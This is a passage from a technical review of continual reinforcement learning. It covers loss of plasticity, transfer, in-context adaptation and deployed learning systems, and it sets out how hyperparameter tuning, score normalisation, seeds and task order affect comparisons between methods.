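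Slippery Ant has since become a standard test. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) changes the friction every 2 million steps. Following the 2024 article, it combines continual backpropagation with an L2 penalty, so its results for the combination do not isolate the effect of replacing units.

### Why studies disagree about fine-tuning

Ahn and colleagues found widespread negative transfer on Meta-World tasks. In 2022, Wołczyk and colleagues had found almost none on the same collection. In their experiments, carrying over the actor, critic and exploration policy helped on 70 of 100 task pairs and clearly hurt on one.

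Part of the conflict comes from how the two studies scored transfer. Ahn and colleagues chose tasks on which a fresh network succeeds almost every time, then compared success after 3 million steps. No agent could score much higher than a fresh network, so transfer could hardly be positive, and an agent that learned twice as fast would get no credit. Wołczyk and colleagues compared whole learning curves over a million steps, so faster learning counted. Carrying over the exploration policy probably helped too. Both studies found that transfer depends strongly on which task comes second.

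In 2026, Sun and colleagues used the learning-curve score and still found negative transfer on Meta-World, so the choice of score is not the whole explanation. They compared methods with an agent that reset its network at every switch, so a positive value in the table means that the method learned faster than a fresh network.

| Sequence | Algorithm | Fine-tuning | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
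| Three small Atari-like games in random order, seven visits | DQN | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Seven modes of Freeway | PPO | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Ten modes of Space Invaders | PPO | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Three random sequences of ten Meta-World tasks | SAC | −0.27 | 0.02 or 0.00 |

Fine-tuning helped most between modes of a single game, where Abbas and colleagues also saw no loss of plasticity. It helped a little when earlier games came back, and it hurt on a mixed set of robot tasks. This suggests that similarity between tasks matters more than whether an agent resets, though the comparisons also differ in algorithm.

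Sun and colleagues' method chooses a starting policy at each task switch. On the robot tasks, it runs ten episodes with each of three candidates, which are the policy from the last task, a policy that combines earlier knowledge, and a random policy. It then starts from the one that earned the most reward and keeps the test episodes as training data, so testing requires no extra episodes. On the Atari-like games, it chose the combined policy 95.1% of the time when the game had appeared before, and tended to choose the random policy for new games.

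The trial can miss negative transfer because it measures how well each candidate performs before training, not how well it learns afterwards. An experienced network could earn slightly more reward than a random one in ten episodes and then get stuck, as the agents did on Ahn and colleagues' pushing task. The Meta-World results suggest that this did not happen often, since transfer stayed near zero, meaning that the method learned about as fast as a fresh network. Its gain over other methods came from remembering earlier tasks. It succeeded on 73% or 77% of attempts across all ten tasks, depending on the version, against 49% for PackNet.

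The reset agent scored only 9% on that final average, but any agent that erases its network at every switch will score close to one tenth, because it can still perform only the last of ten tasks. Researchers use reset agents to judge how fast other agents learn, which the final average doesn't measure.

### Adapting with frozen weights

An agent with a memory can adapt even when its weights are frozen, and researchers now train models to do this on purpose. In in-context reinforcement learning, a model receives its current observation $o_t$ together with a record of past actions, rewards and other evidence, the context $C_t$. It chooses actions from

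$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$$

where the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. All adaptation happens because $C_t$ changes.

One way to build such a model is algorithm distillation. Researchers record the entire training history of an ordinary learning algorithm and train a model to predict the next action in the record. The model learns to reproduce the algorithm's improvement as well as its final behaviour, so it can get better over repeated attempts at a new task without weight updates.

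Freezing the weights of an agent without memory stops it from adapting at all, but an agent with memory can still adapt through that memory. A study that compares a learner with a "frozen policy" therefore has to report whether the frozen agent kept its memory.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey from July 2026, proposes comparisons that hold the model fixed and vary what it receives:

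| Evidence given to the model | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No history | Whether a fixed policy already copes |
| Recent history only | Whether older memories help or hurt |
| Full history | Whether choosing among memories matters |
| Memories retrieved at random, by similarity or by a learned rule | Whether retrieval finds evidence that still holds |
| History since the last change, cut by the researcher | What it is worth to know when to forget |
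| Current evidence plus convincing outdated evidence | How far old evidence can mislead the model |

A simplified version of Health Gathering shows why one comparison is not enough. The first 30 medkits heal, the next 30 harm, and the last 30 heal. The agent observes each medkit's effect whether or not it takes the medkit. It takes the next one if its context is empty or if at least half the effects in its context were good.

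| Context | Mistakes while medkits harm | Mistakes after they heal again |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 30 | 0 |
| Last five medkits | 3 | 3 |
| Cleared by the researcher at each change | 1 | 0 |

Recent history looks much better than full history here, but it is less reliable when nothing changes. If a medkit shows a good effect only 70% of the time, the last five uses suggest the wrong conclusion 16% of the time, while a long history almost never does. The survey therefore calls for at least one test where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should bring it back. An agent could do well without being able to tell which evidence still applies, either by using only recent events in a world that drifts one way or by keeping everything in a stable one.

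The survey measures the damage done by outdated evidence as the model's return with valid evidence alone minus its return with outdated evidence mixed in. If those returns are 0.8 and 0.5, the model's sensitivity is 0.3. The two contexts should be identical apart from the outdated material. That material should be strong enough to mislead the model, such as a recording of excellent play under the old rules, because the model would ignore weak evidence anyway.

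Using context takes resources, just as retraining does. The survey suggests dividing the gain over a model with no history by the context length plus a penalty for each retrieval. If 30,000 tokens of history raise the score by 0.30 and 5,000 tokens raise it by 0.25, the shorter context gains five times as much per token.

Success also depends on the model's training histories. Most come from tasks that never change, so the model learns to treat old evidence as reliable. The survey recommends training on histories in which a strategy stops working and should be abandoned.

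The survey proposes these tests but does not report results. It suggests using CRLMaze to compare a trained, frozen policy, which could detect changes in texture or lighting only from its own history, with agents that keep updating their weights. The agent in the original benchmark has no memory, so this experiment would need a different one.

### What deployed systems show

Most celebrated reinforcement learning systems stopped learning before deployment. Behdin and colleagues list the Go program AlphaGo, the Dota 2 team OpenAI Five, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors as examples. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* explains why a fixed controller was enough for a racing agent that beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo. The agent had an accurate simulator to practise in, and the rules of the game did not change between races.

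When conditions change, the usual response is periodic retraining. The survey describes a cycle for health apps and similar systems in which an algorithm learns while people use it, staff analyse the data after the trial, and a redesigned version is used in the next trial. Health technology and people's habits change over a few years, so the redesign may alter what the algorithm measures and which actions it can take. An algorithm that only updated its weights could not make those changes.

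Behdin and colleagues argue in a June 2026 position paper that a deployed agent should never stop learning if it falls short of the best policy and still receives a reward signal. They give four reasons why the agent's world keeps changing: its own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people change the agent's goals, and situations arise that training never covered.

In their experiment, an agent swings a pendulum upright while a damping term $b_t$ grows over time, as if the joint were rusting. The damping slows the rod in proportion to its speed. For a rod with a mass and length of 1 turning at 3 radians per second, the agent needs an extra torque of 0.5 to offset a damping of 0.5. One agent learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

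On an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, copies made while the joint was still smooth got worse as the rust built up, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The ordinary pendulum is a good control because it shows that freezing by itself did no harm. The experiment covered 30 runs, but it used one small problem with steady drift in one direction, and Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. It also did not include an agent that retrains at intervals, which is what a company would do in practice.

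Periodic retraining gives a sawtooth curve, in which performance decays until someone retrains the model and then jumps back up. How much this loses depends on the cost of each retraining. Suppose performance falls by a further $d$ of daily revenue each day, and retraining costs $K$ and restores it fully. Retraining every $T$ days costs on average

$$\frac{dT}{2} + \frac{K}{T}$$

per day, which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2K/d}$. With a decay of 1% a day and a retraining cost of 8% of one day's revenue, the best interval is four days and the cost is 4% of revenue. If retraining cost only 0.5%, the best interval would be one day and the cost 1%. Cheap retraining therefore brings the sawtooth close to continual learning.

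Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining and continual learning are both ways of learning after deployment. They object that people decide when to retrain, while a continual learner could decide for itself when and how to update. Whether an agent would choose better moments than its developers is an empirical question that their evidence from industry does not settle.

Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, is one of their main examples. But its model stays fixed between its developers' updates, so the tool could equally be an example of very frequent retraining. The improvement in accepted suggestions was published without a comparison with daily or weekly updates.

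Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers is closer to continual learning, because it updates its value estimates from matches as they happen. Behdin and colleagues describe its 2021 launch as the first documented case of its kind. According to the company's engineers, the system let drivers complete millions of extra rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live use. This is a serious test, but one policy can affect the other's results, because drivers it has moved across the city are still there after the switch. Behdin and colleagues report no comparison with a frequently retrained matching policy, so the extra revenue could come from using live data, from updating continuously or from both.

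Behdin and colleagues also answer the objection that a company can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed policy either becomes unsafe as the world changes or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. That is true, but it does not show that a learning policy is safer. In Coursey and colleagues' experiments, methods generally failed to stay within a safety limit and keep old skills at the same time. Another objection is that rewards often disappear after release. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has plenty of sensors to score it in the factory but gets very little feedback in a home. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply to systems without a reliable reward.

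The evidence from deployment consists of a few accounts, and the companies themselves reported the two commercial results. Neither company reported a comparison of a frozen policy, a periodically retrained one and a continual learner under the same conditions. Cursor Tab would be a good product for this test, because the company could assign users to the three versions at random and one programmer's suggestions have little effect on another's. A ride-hailing company could not do this within one city, since all three policies would be competing for the same drivers.

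## Tuning, normalisation and comparison across scenarios

A comparison between a continual learner, a retrained agent and a frozen one is fair only if researchers set up all three equally well. Every agent has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a person chooses before training. DQN has more than 14. How researchers choose these settings and combine scores from different scenarios can change which method scores best.

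### Lifetime tuning

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by running the agent for the full length of the experiment with each of many combinations and keeping the one that scores best. They then report the agent's score over the same length. On Atari games, for example, tuning runs and reported runs both last 200 million frames.

In a changing environment, this lifetime tuning gives the agent information about its future. Suppose the medkits in Health Gathering turn poisonous halfway through a run of a million steps. A search over full runs will favour a learning rate high enough to cope with the switch, so the agent's settings already suit the change even though it receives no signal of it. *Three scenarios for continual learning*, a study of image classifiers, raised the same objection in 2019, arguing that a search using data from every task breaks the rule that a continual learner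 visits each task once, in sequence. The researchers ran such searches anyway, to give the competing methods their best chance.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue for limiting the search to a fraction of the agent's life. For a run of $n$ steps, the researchers try each combination for only

$$\left\lfloor \frac{k\,n}{100} \right\rfloor$$

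steps, where $k$ is a percentage. They pick the best combination, fix it, and run new agents with it for all $n$ steps. If $k$ is 1 and the run lasts 10 million steps, each combination gets 100,000 steps.

In experiments with DQN and SAC, all the algorithms succeeded equally under lifetime tuning, so the results could not show which ones suit continual learning. When tuning was limited, recent continual-learning algorithms outperformed the standard ones.

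The first result shows that a plain algorithm can match the special methods if someone chooses its settings with knowledge of the whole run, not that the special methods are useless. A company with an accurate simulator of its entire deployment might reasonably tune this way, but most companies have no such simulator.

### Four environments and a short search

An earlier version of the paper, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the experiments in detail:

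| Environment | What changes | Length of run | Tuning window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, where a paddle catches falling balls | Two entries of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps ($k$ = 1) |
| Continuing cart-pole | Nothing | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps ($k$ = 1) |
| Simulated four-legged robot | The task switches from walking to running halfway through | 1 million steps | 10,000 training steps of walking ($k$ = 1) |
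| Jelly Bean World | The value of some items flips every 150,000 steps | 1.5 million steps | 300,000 steps ($k$ = 20) |

The robot used SAC and the other three environments used DQN. In Catch and cart-pole, DQN's performance collapsed after the tuning window ended. The robot learned to walk faster with the tuned settings than with SAC's published defaults, but it learned almost nothing after the switch to running.

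The cart-pole task never changes, so the agent's collapse there cannot come from a failure to adapt to change. A short search favours settings that learn quickly, even if they are unstable later. In Catch, the one-percent search selected a learning rate of 0.001, while a search over the full run selected 0.0001. In cart-pole, the one-percent search selected exploration on 1% of steps instead of 10%. Mesbahi and colleagues tried selecting settings by the area under the learning curve, the score in the last tenth of the window, and the score of the worst run. Using the worst run tended to give more cautious settings, but none of the three criteria prevented the collapse.

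They then added methods meant to keep networks able to learn. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and W0 regularisation penalises weights for moving away from their initial values. The CReLU activation function passes on both the positive and negative parts of each input. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, and weight normalisation separates the size of the weights from their direction. PT-DQN combines a permanent network that changes slowly with a transient one that corrects it and is periodically cleared.

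| Environment | Methods that helped most | Methods that failed or faded |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | All except layer normalisation | Layer normalisation, under two of the three selection rules |
| Cart-pole | Layer normalisation, then PT-DQN | L2 and W0 declined steadily; CReLU did poorly under two rules |
| Walking to running | CReLU, especially with weight normalisation | W0 did worse than plain SAC |
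| Jelly Bean World | W0, with L2 and PT-DQN also helping | Layer normalisation; CReLU collapsed after the third swap |

The continual-learning methods did better as a group than the plain algorithms. However, W0 was best in Jelly Bean World but harmful on the robot, and layer normalisation was best in cart-pole but failed in Jelly Bean World. The experiments give stronger support for testing with limited tuning than for any one method.

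Mesbahi and colleagues argue that a 1% search is not so strict that failure is inevitable, because several simple additions did well under it.

### Choosing k, and what the limit leaves open

Mesbahi and colleagues recommend a $k$ that gives the agent time to perform fairly well and experience some, but not all, of the changes. In Jelly Bean World, 20% of the run covers each version of the rewards once, while a 1% window would last 15,000 steps and end long before the first swap. They also suggest trying several values. In Catch and cart-pole, DQN's lifetime performance improved as the window widened in steps from 1% to 100%. In Jelly Bean World, CReLU did badly with 1% and better with more, while layer normalisation did fairly well with 1% and worst with 20%. A study that reports only one value of $k$ can therefore favour a method by accident.

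Researchers outside continual learning also sometimes tune on part of a run. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned for about 40 million steps in most environments and scored the agents at 80 million, which amounts to $k$ = 50. It also ran some agents for a billion steps to check that they stayed stable.

The test limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. The ranges published for DQN on Catch allow 960 hyperparameter combinations. If the researchers tried all of them with ten runs each, the search took 960 million steps, or 96 times the agent's lifetime. Nobody tuning a controller in a real water-treatment plant could collect that much experience. A stricter version of the test would cap the total number of steps across all trials.

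The range of settings searched matters too. For the robot, the search covered replay buffers of 512, 1,000 or 10,000 samples, while SAC's default is a million. It also left out the default learning rate. The search therefore could not have chosen the default settings it was compared with. Even if it had included the default buffer, a search this short could not have shown the value of a large one, because an agent that has taken only 20,000 steps cannot come close to filling it. Some of the failure at running may therefore come from the ranges searched and not from the principle of tuning early.

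Some methods can also get larger hyperparameter searches than others. In Jelly Bean World, the published ranges give 48 combinations for plain DQN and 432 for PT-DQN. PT-DQN also trained on batches of 256 samples, against 64 for the others, although the researchers halved the width of its layers to compensate for its second network. W0 still did better than PT-DQN, so the larger search was not enough to put PT-DQN first, but it makes PT-DQN's lead over plain DQN harder to interpret.

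Tuning on the start of a run helps only if later conditions resemble the early ones. In the simulated parking experiments of *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings tuned on perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, where PPO needed different learning rates, larger buffers and batches, and longer training. The paper raises the question of how to choose settings for tasks that are still unknown, and suggests that agents may have to tune themselves while running.

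For an agent meant to run indefinitely, any window is arbitrary. *The Cell Must Go On* notes that settings that work well for 400,000 frames of an Atari game often differ from those that work for 200 million. The paper describes its reuse of mini-game settings as a pragmatic choice that leaves the question open.

In practice, designers can also revise the algorithm between deployments, as in the health apps that *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes. An experiment could imitate this by allowing a small search at several fixed points in the run, using only the data collected up to then. This would measure the designers' procedure along with the algorithm, which may be what a company wants to know.

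### Tuning on one scenario and scoring on another

Researchers can also tune on one scenario and test on another. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested this on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. They built two sequences with the same number of tasks but different images, tried 30 random combinations of settings on one, and scored the best combination on the other. They ran each combination, and the final test, on five class orders.

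Cha and Cho ran more than 8,000 experiments and found that most of the leading methods failed to reach the performance reported in their original papers, with the newest methods falling furthest short. When they tuned on the same images they tested on, later methods still generally did better, as in the published results. This suggests that part of the apparent progress came from fitting settings to a familiar benchmark. They add that many earlier studies had chosen settings directly on the test data.

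These results are for classification, and a similar check in reinforcement learning could turn out differently. It would be easy to run in ViZDoom by tuning on four of COOM's eight scenarios, scoring on the other four, and then swapping the two halves.

Settings tuned on one benchmark can work nearly as well on others. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), which studies language-model agents that learn new skills, chose its settings on 400 tasks from one benchmark and kept them for every other test. When the researchers chose settings separately for each of three benchmarks, the test score changed by at most 0.4 points, from 72.9 to 73.3. A small check like this gives direct evidence that a method does not depend on careful tuning.

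### How an average chooses a winner

Suppose method X scores 900 points in one scenario and 20 in another, while method Y scores 800 and 60. The average depends on how the researcher scales the points:

| Scale | Method X | Method Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 460 | 430 | X |
| Divided by ceilings of 1,000 and 100 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Y |
| Divided by ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 | X |

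The agents are the same in every row. Raw points favour X because more points are available in the first scenario. The second scenario has a ceiling of 100, so Y's 40-point lead there is worth 0.4 after normalisation, which outweighs X's lead of 0.1 in the first.

The general rule is simple. A normalised score subtracts a weak reference and divides by the distance between the weak and strong references. The subtraction moves both methods by the same amount, so only the distances affect the ranking. If they are $D_1$ and $D_2$, X wins when

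$$\frac{100}{D_1} > \frac{40}{D_2}$$

With $D_1$ at 1,000, X wins if $D_2$ is above 400 and Y wins if it is below.

The strong reference is usually an agent the researchers trained themselves. Suppose most of the reward in the second scenario is behind a locked door. A reference agent that never finds the key might score 100 points, while one that explores better would score 1,000. Whether X or Y comes first would then depend on the quality of an agent that is not part of the comparison. The forward-transfer score has a related weakness, because its denominator gives extra weight to losses on easy tasks.

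CRLMaze shows the same effect in published data. The raw averages of continued training and fixed-time EWC are almost equal, at 362 and 361. Dividing each scenario's scores by the best score any method achieved there puts fixed-time EWC ahead, 0.76 to 0.69. It did best in Light, where all the scores are low and so have little weight in the raw average. CRLMaze also reports different winners in different scenarios, which neither average shows.

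The geometric mean, the square root of the two scores' product, is 134 for X and 219 for Y. Rescaling a scenario cannot change that order, because it multiplies both methods' results by the same factor. But the geometric mean does not work for zero or negative scores, which are common in CRLMaze, and it treats a rise from 20 to 60 as equal to a rise from 300 to 900. Counting the scenarios each method wins gives a tie and ignores the size of each lead.

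A benchmark's mix of scenarios also affects how much each task counts towards the overall average. COOM averages over five sequences, including CD4 and CD8. The four CD4 tasks, all versions of Run and Gun, appear again in CD8, so they count twice.

Reporting results for each scenario avoids these choices. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), which studies agents that draw on their earlier policies, reports results for each task over seven runs. By one measure of early learning, its method needed 660 steps on one task, while a competitor, SER-s, needed 2,560. On another task, SER-s needed 510 steps and the study's method needed 800. A reader interested in one task can learn more from these numbers than from their mean.

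### Task order and the first task

Most benchmarks use the same task order in every run, so their results may hold only for that order. In ARROW's Atari games, reversing the order changed which method reached the performance threshold. In the pole-balancing experiment, ending on Jupiter instead of Earth might have hidden the forgetting.

The first task needs separate treatment because an agent has no earlier experience to transfer to it, so the agent's score there measures ordinary learning. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* therefore leaves the first task out of its overall comparison. The first task still influences later results. In COOM, the L2 penalty seemed to fix the agent's mix of actions after the first task, so a different first task might have changed L2's rank.

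Eight tasks have 40,320 possible orders, far too many to test. Rotating the list requires only eight orders and puts each task in every position once. Researchers who already plan ten runs per method could instead give each run its own random order without extra training, provided that every method gets the same ten orders. The variation between runs would then include the effect of order. A narrow interval from ten runs in one order does not show that results would be similar in other orders.

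### Seeds and the luck of the search

A random seed determines a run's initial weights and chance events, so runs with different seeds can produce very different scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.50 on either side of it with three runs, 0.14 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Three runs are therefore too few to distinguish a method that scores 0.6 from one that scores 0.8. The maze benchmark from Kobanda and colleagues used three runs per method, so small differences between its methods' scores are weak evidence that one method is better.

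Searching for settings adds another error. Suppose 30 combinations are equally good, with a true score of 0.50. If researchers run each one three times, the best-looking combination will average about 0.74 by luck. With 20 runs each, it will average about 0.59. In both cases, new runs of that combination would average 0.50. Reporting scores from the search itself therefore favours methods with more combinations to try, because they have more chances to get lucky.

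The remedy is to score the chosen settings on new seeds. The AgarCL paper searched for settings on each mini-game with three seeds and reported ten new runs. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a study of agents that can consult an expert during training, gave every method 30 tuning trials, each with 20 runs of up to a million steps, and stopped weak trials early. It then trained 100 new agents for each final result, or 50 on one task because of limited memory.

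Giving each method the same number of trials still doesn't make the comparison perfectly even. The study's own method had two more settings to tune than its base algorithm, so its 30 trials had to cover a larger space. That disadvantage is reasonable, since anyone using the method would face it too.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* also varies one setting at a time and reports the lowest and highest resulting averages. This range shows how much the choice of setting matters. The researchers state that it is not a confidence interval, which would show how much the mean might change with new runs.

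### Labels, heads and replay

A method's rank can depend on how much information the agent receives. In COOM, L2 ranked well above VCL when each task had its own output head, but slightly below it when all tasks shared one.

Task information can enter training in ways that are easy to overlook. Caccia and colleagues' recurrent agent chooses its actions without a task label, but Meinert and colleagues point out that its training kept separate buffers for the current task and for old ones. Training therefore required knowing when the task changed, even though the policy was not given this information. Caccia and colleagues suggested sampling recent experience more often to avoid this requirement.

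Separate heads can also change what a test measures. If the same image calls for opposite actions under two goals, an agent with a single head and no goal label may fail because it does not know which goal applies. Meinert and colleagues describe a method that stores a head for each goal and uses rewards during testing to find the right one, which helps to distinguish losing a skill from failing to identify the goal. For Health Gathering, a researcher could run the test with and without the label. A much higher score with the label would suggest that the agent still has the skill but cannot tell when to use it.

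Forgetting scores also depend on replay buffer size, as the parking experiment and Poole and colleagues' repeated sequences showed. A method with a buffer of a million samples should therefore be compared with a baseline that has a buffer of the same size.

### Unequal computation

Two agents that take the same number of steps in the environment may use very different amounts of computation and memory. One may update its network four times per step or store a new network for every task. Cha and Cho found that several leading classifiers needed long training times or many extra parameters, which their accuracy alone did not show. A plain agent given the same resources might close part of the performance gap. In reinforcement learning, the obvious test is to give fine-tuning a larger network or more updates per step until it uses as much computation and memory as the new method.

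*Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) found that the ranking of continual-learning methods also changed with the number of layers trained. The researchers used the same settings at every depth, and they acknowledge that some of the changes may come from settings that suited one depth better than another. Repeating the search for settings at each depth would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the settings, but it would multiply the compute needed.

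### Changes that suit the method

Researchers who propose a method usually also design the change it has to handle. *Tracking Drift* chose its drift sizes by hand, and its own bound on the loss shows why the choice matters. With both constants set to 1, the bound is $\xi/\lambda + \lambda$ per step for a change of size $\xi$ and an exploration weight $\lambda$. Compare a cautious agent with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and an exploratory one with $\lambda$ = 1:

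| Size of change | Cautious agent's bound | Exploratory agent's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **0.20** | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.10 | **1.50** |

An experiment with changes of 0.5 would favour exploration, and one with changes of 0.01 would favour caution. Either would be honest, but its results would support claims only about the size of change it tested.

The same applies to environments without scheduled changes. The frozen agents in AgarCL collapsed with eight opponents but not with four, and the designers chose both numbers. A fair test covers a range of change sizes, including no change, that the researchers choose before they see any results. The test without change shows whether a method's adaptability lowers its performance in a stable environment.

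### What a report needs to include

For a reader to check a claim that one agent adapts better than another, a report has to contain at least the following:

| Item | What to publish | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The mean, interval and number of runs for each scenario, with the individual runs if possible | Whether one scenario or a few lucky runs produced the lead |
| Reference scores | The raw scores of the weak and strong references in each scenario, and how the researchers trained them | Whether another ceiling would change the ranking |
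| Change schedule | When, how far and in what order conditions changed, how the researchers chose this, and what they told the agent | Whether the result covers more than one kind of change |
| Tuning budget | The range of settings, the number of combinations, the steps and runs for each, the selection rule and the scenarios used | Whether every method had an equal search, and whether it used later parts of the run |
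| Baselines | Fine-tuned, freshly trained and frozen agents, with the same search and their memory and computing time | Whether continued learning helped, and at what cost |

The entries for a vision-only experiment in ViZDoom could be quite short. The wall textures change three times, at random moments that the agent is not told about, and the researchers repeat the experiment without texture changes. They try 30 combinations of settings for each method, with five runs of 100,000 steps each, on two scenarios that do not appear in the final test. The final test uses 20 new runs in each of four scenarios, and each run has its own order of textures. The report gives raw scores for a random agent and for an agent trained on each texture alone, so that readers can apply a different scale from the researchers'.
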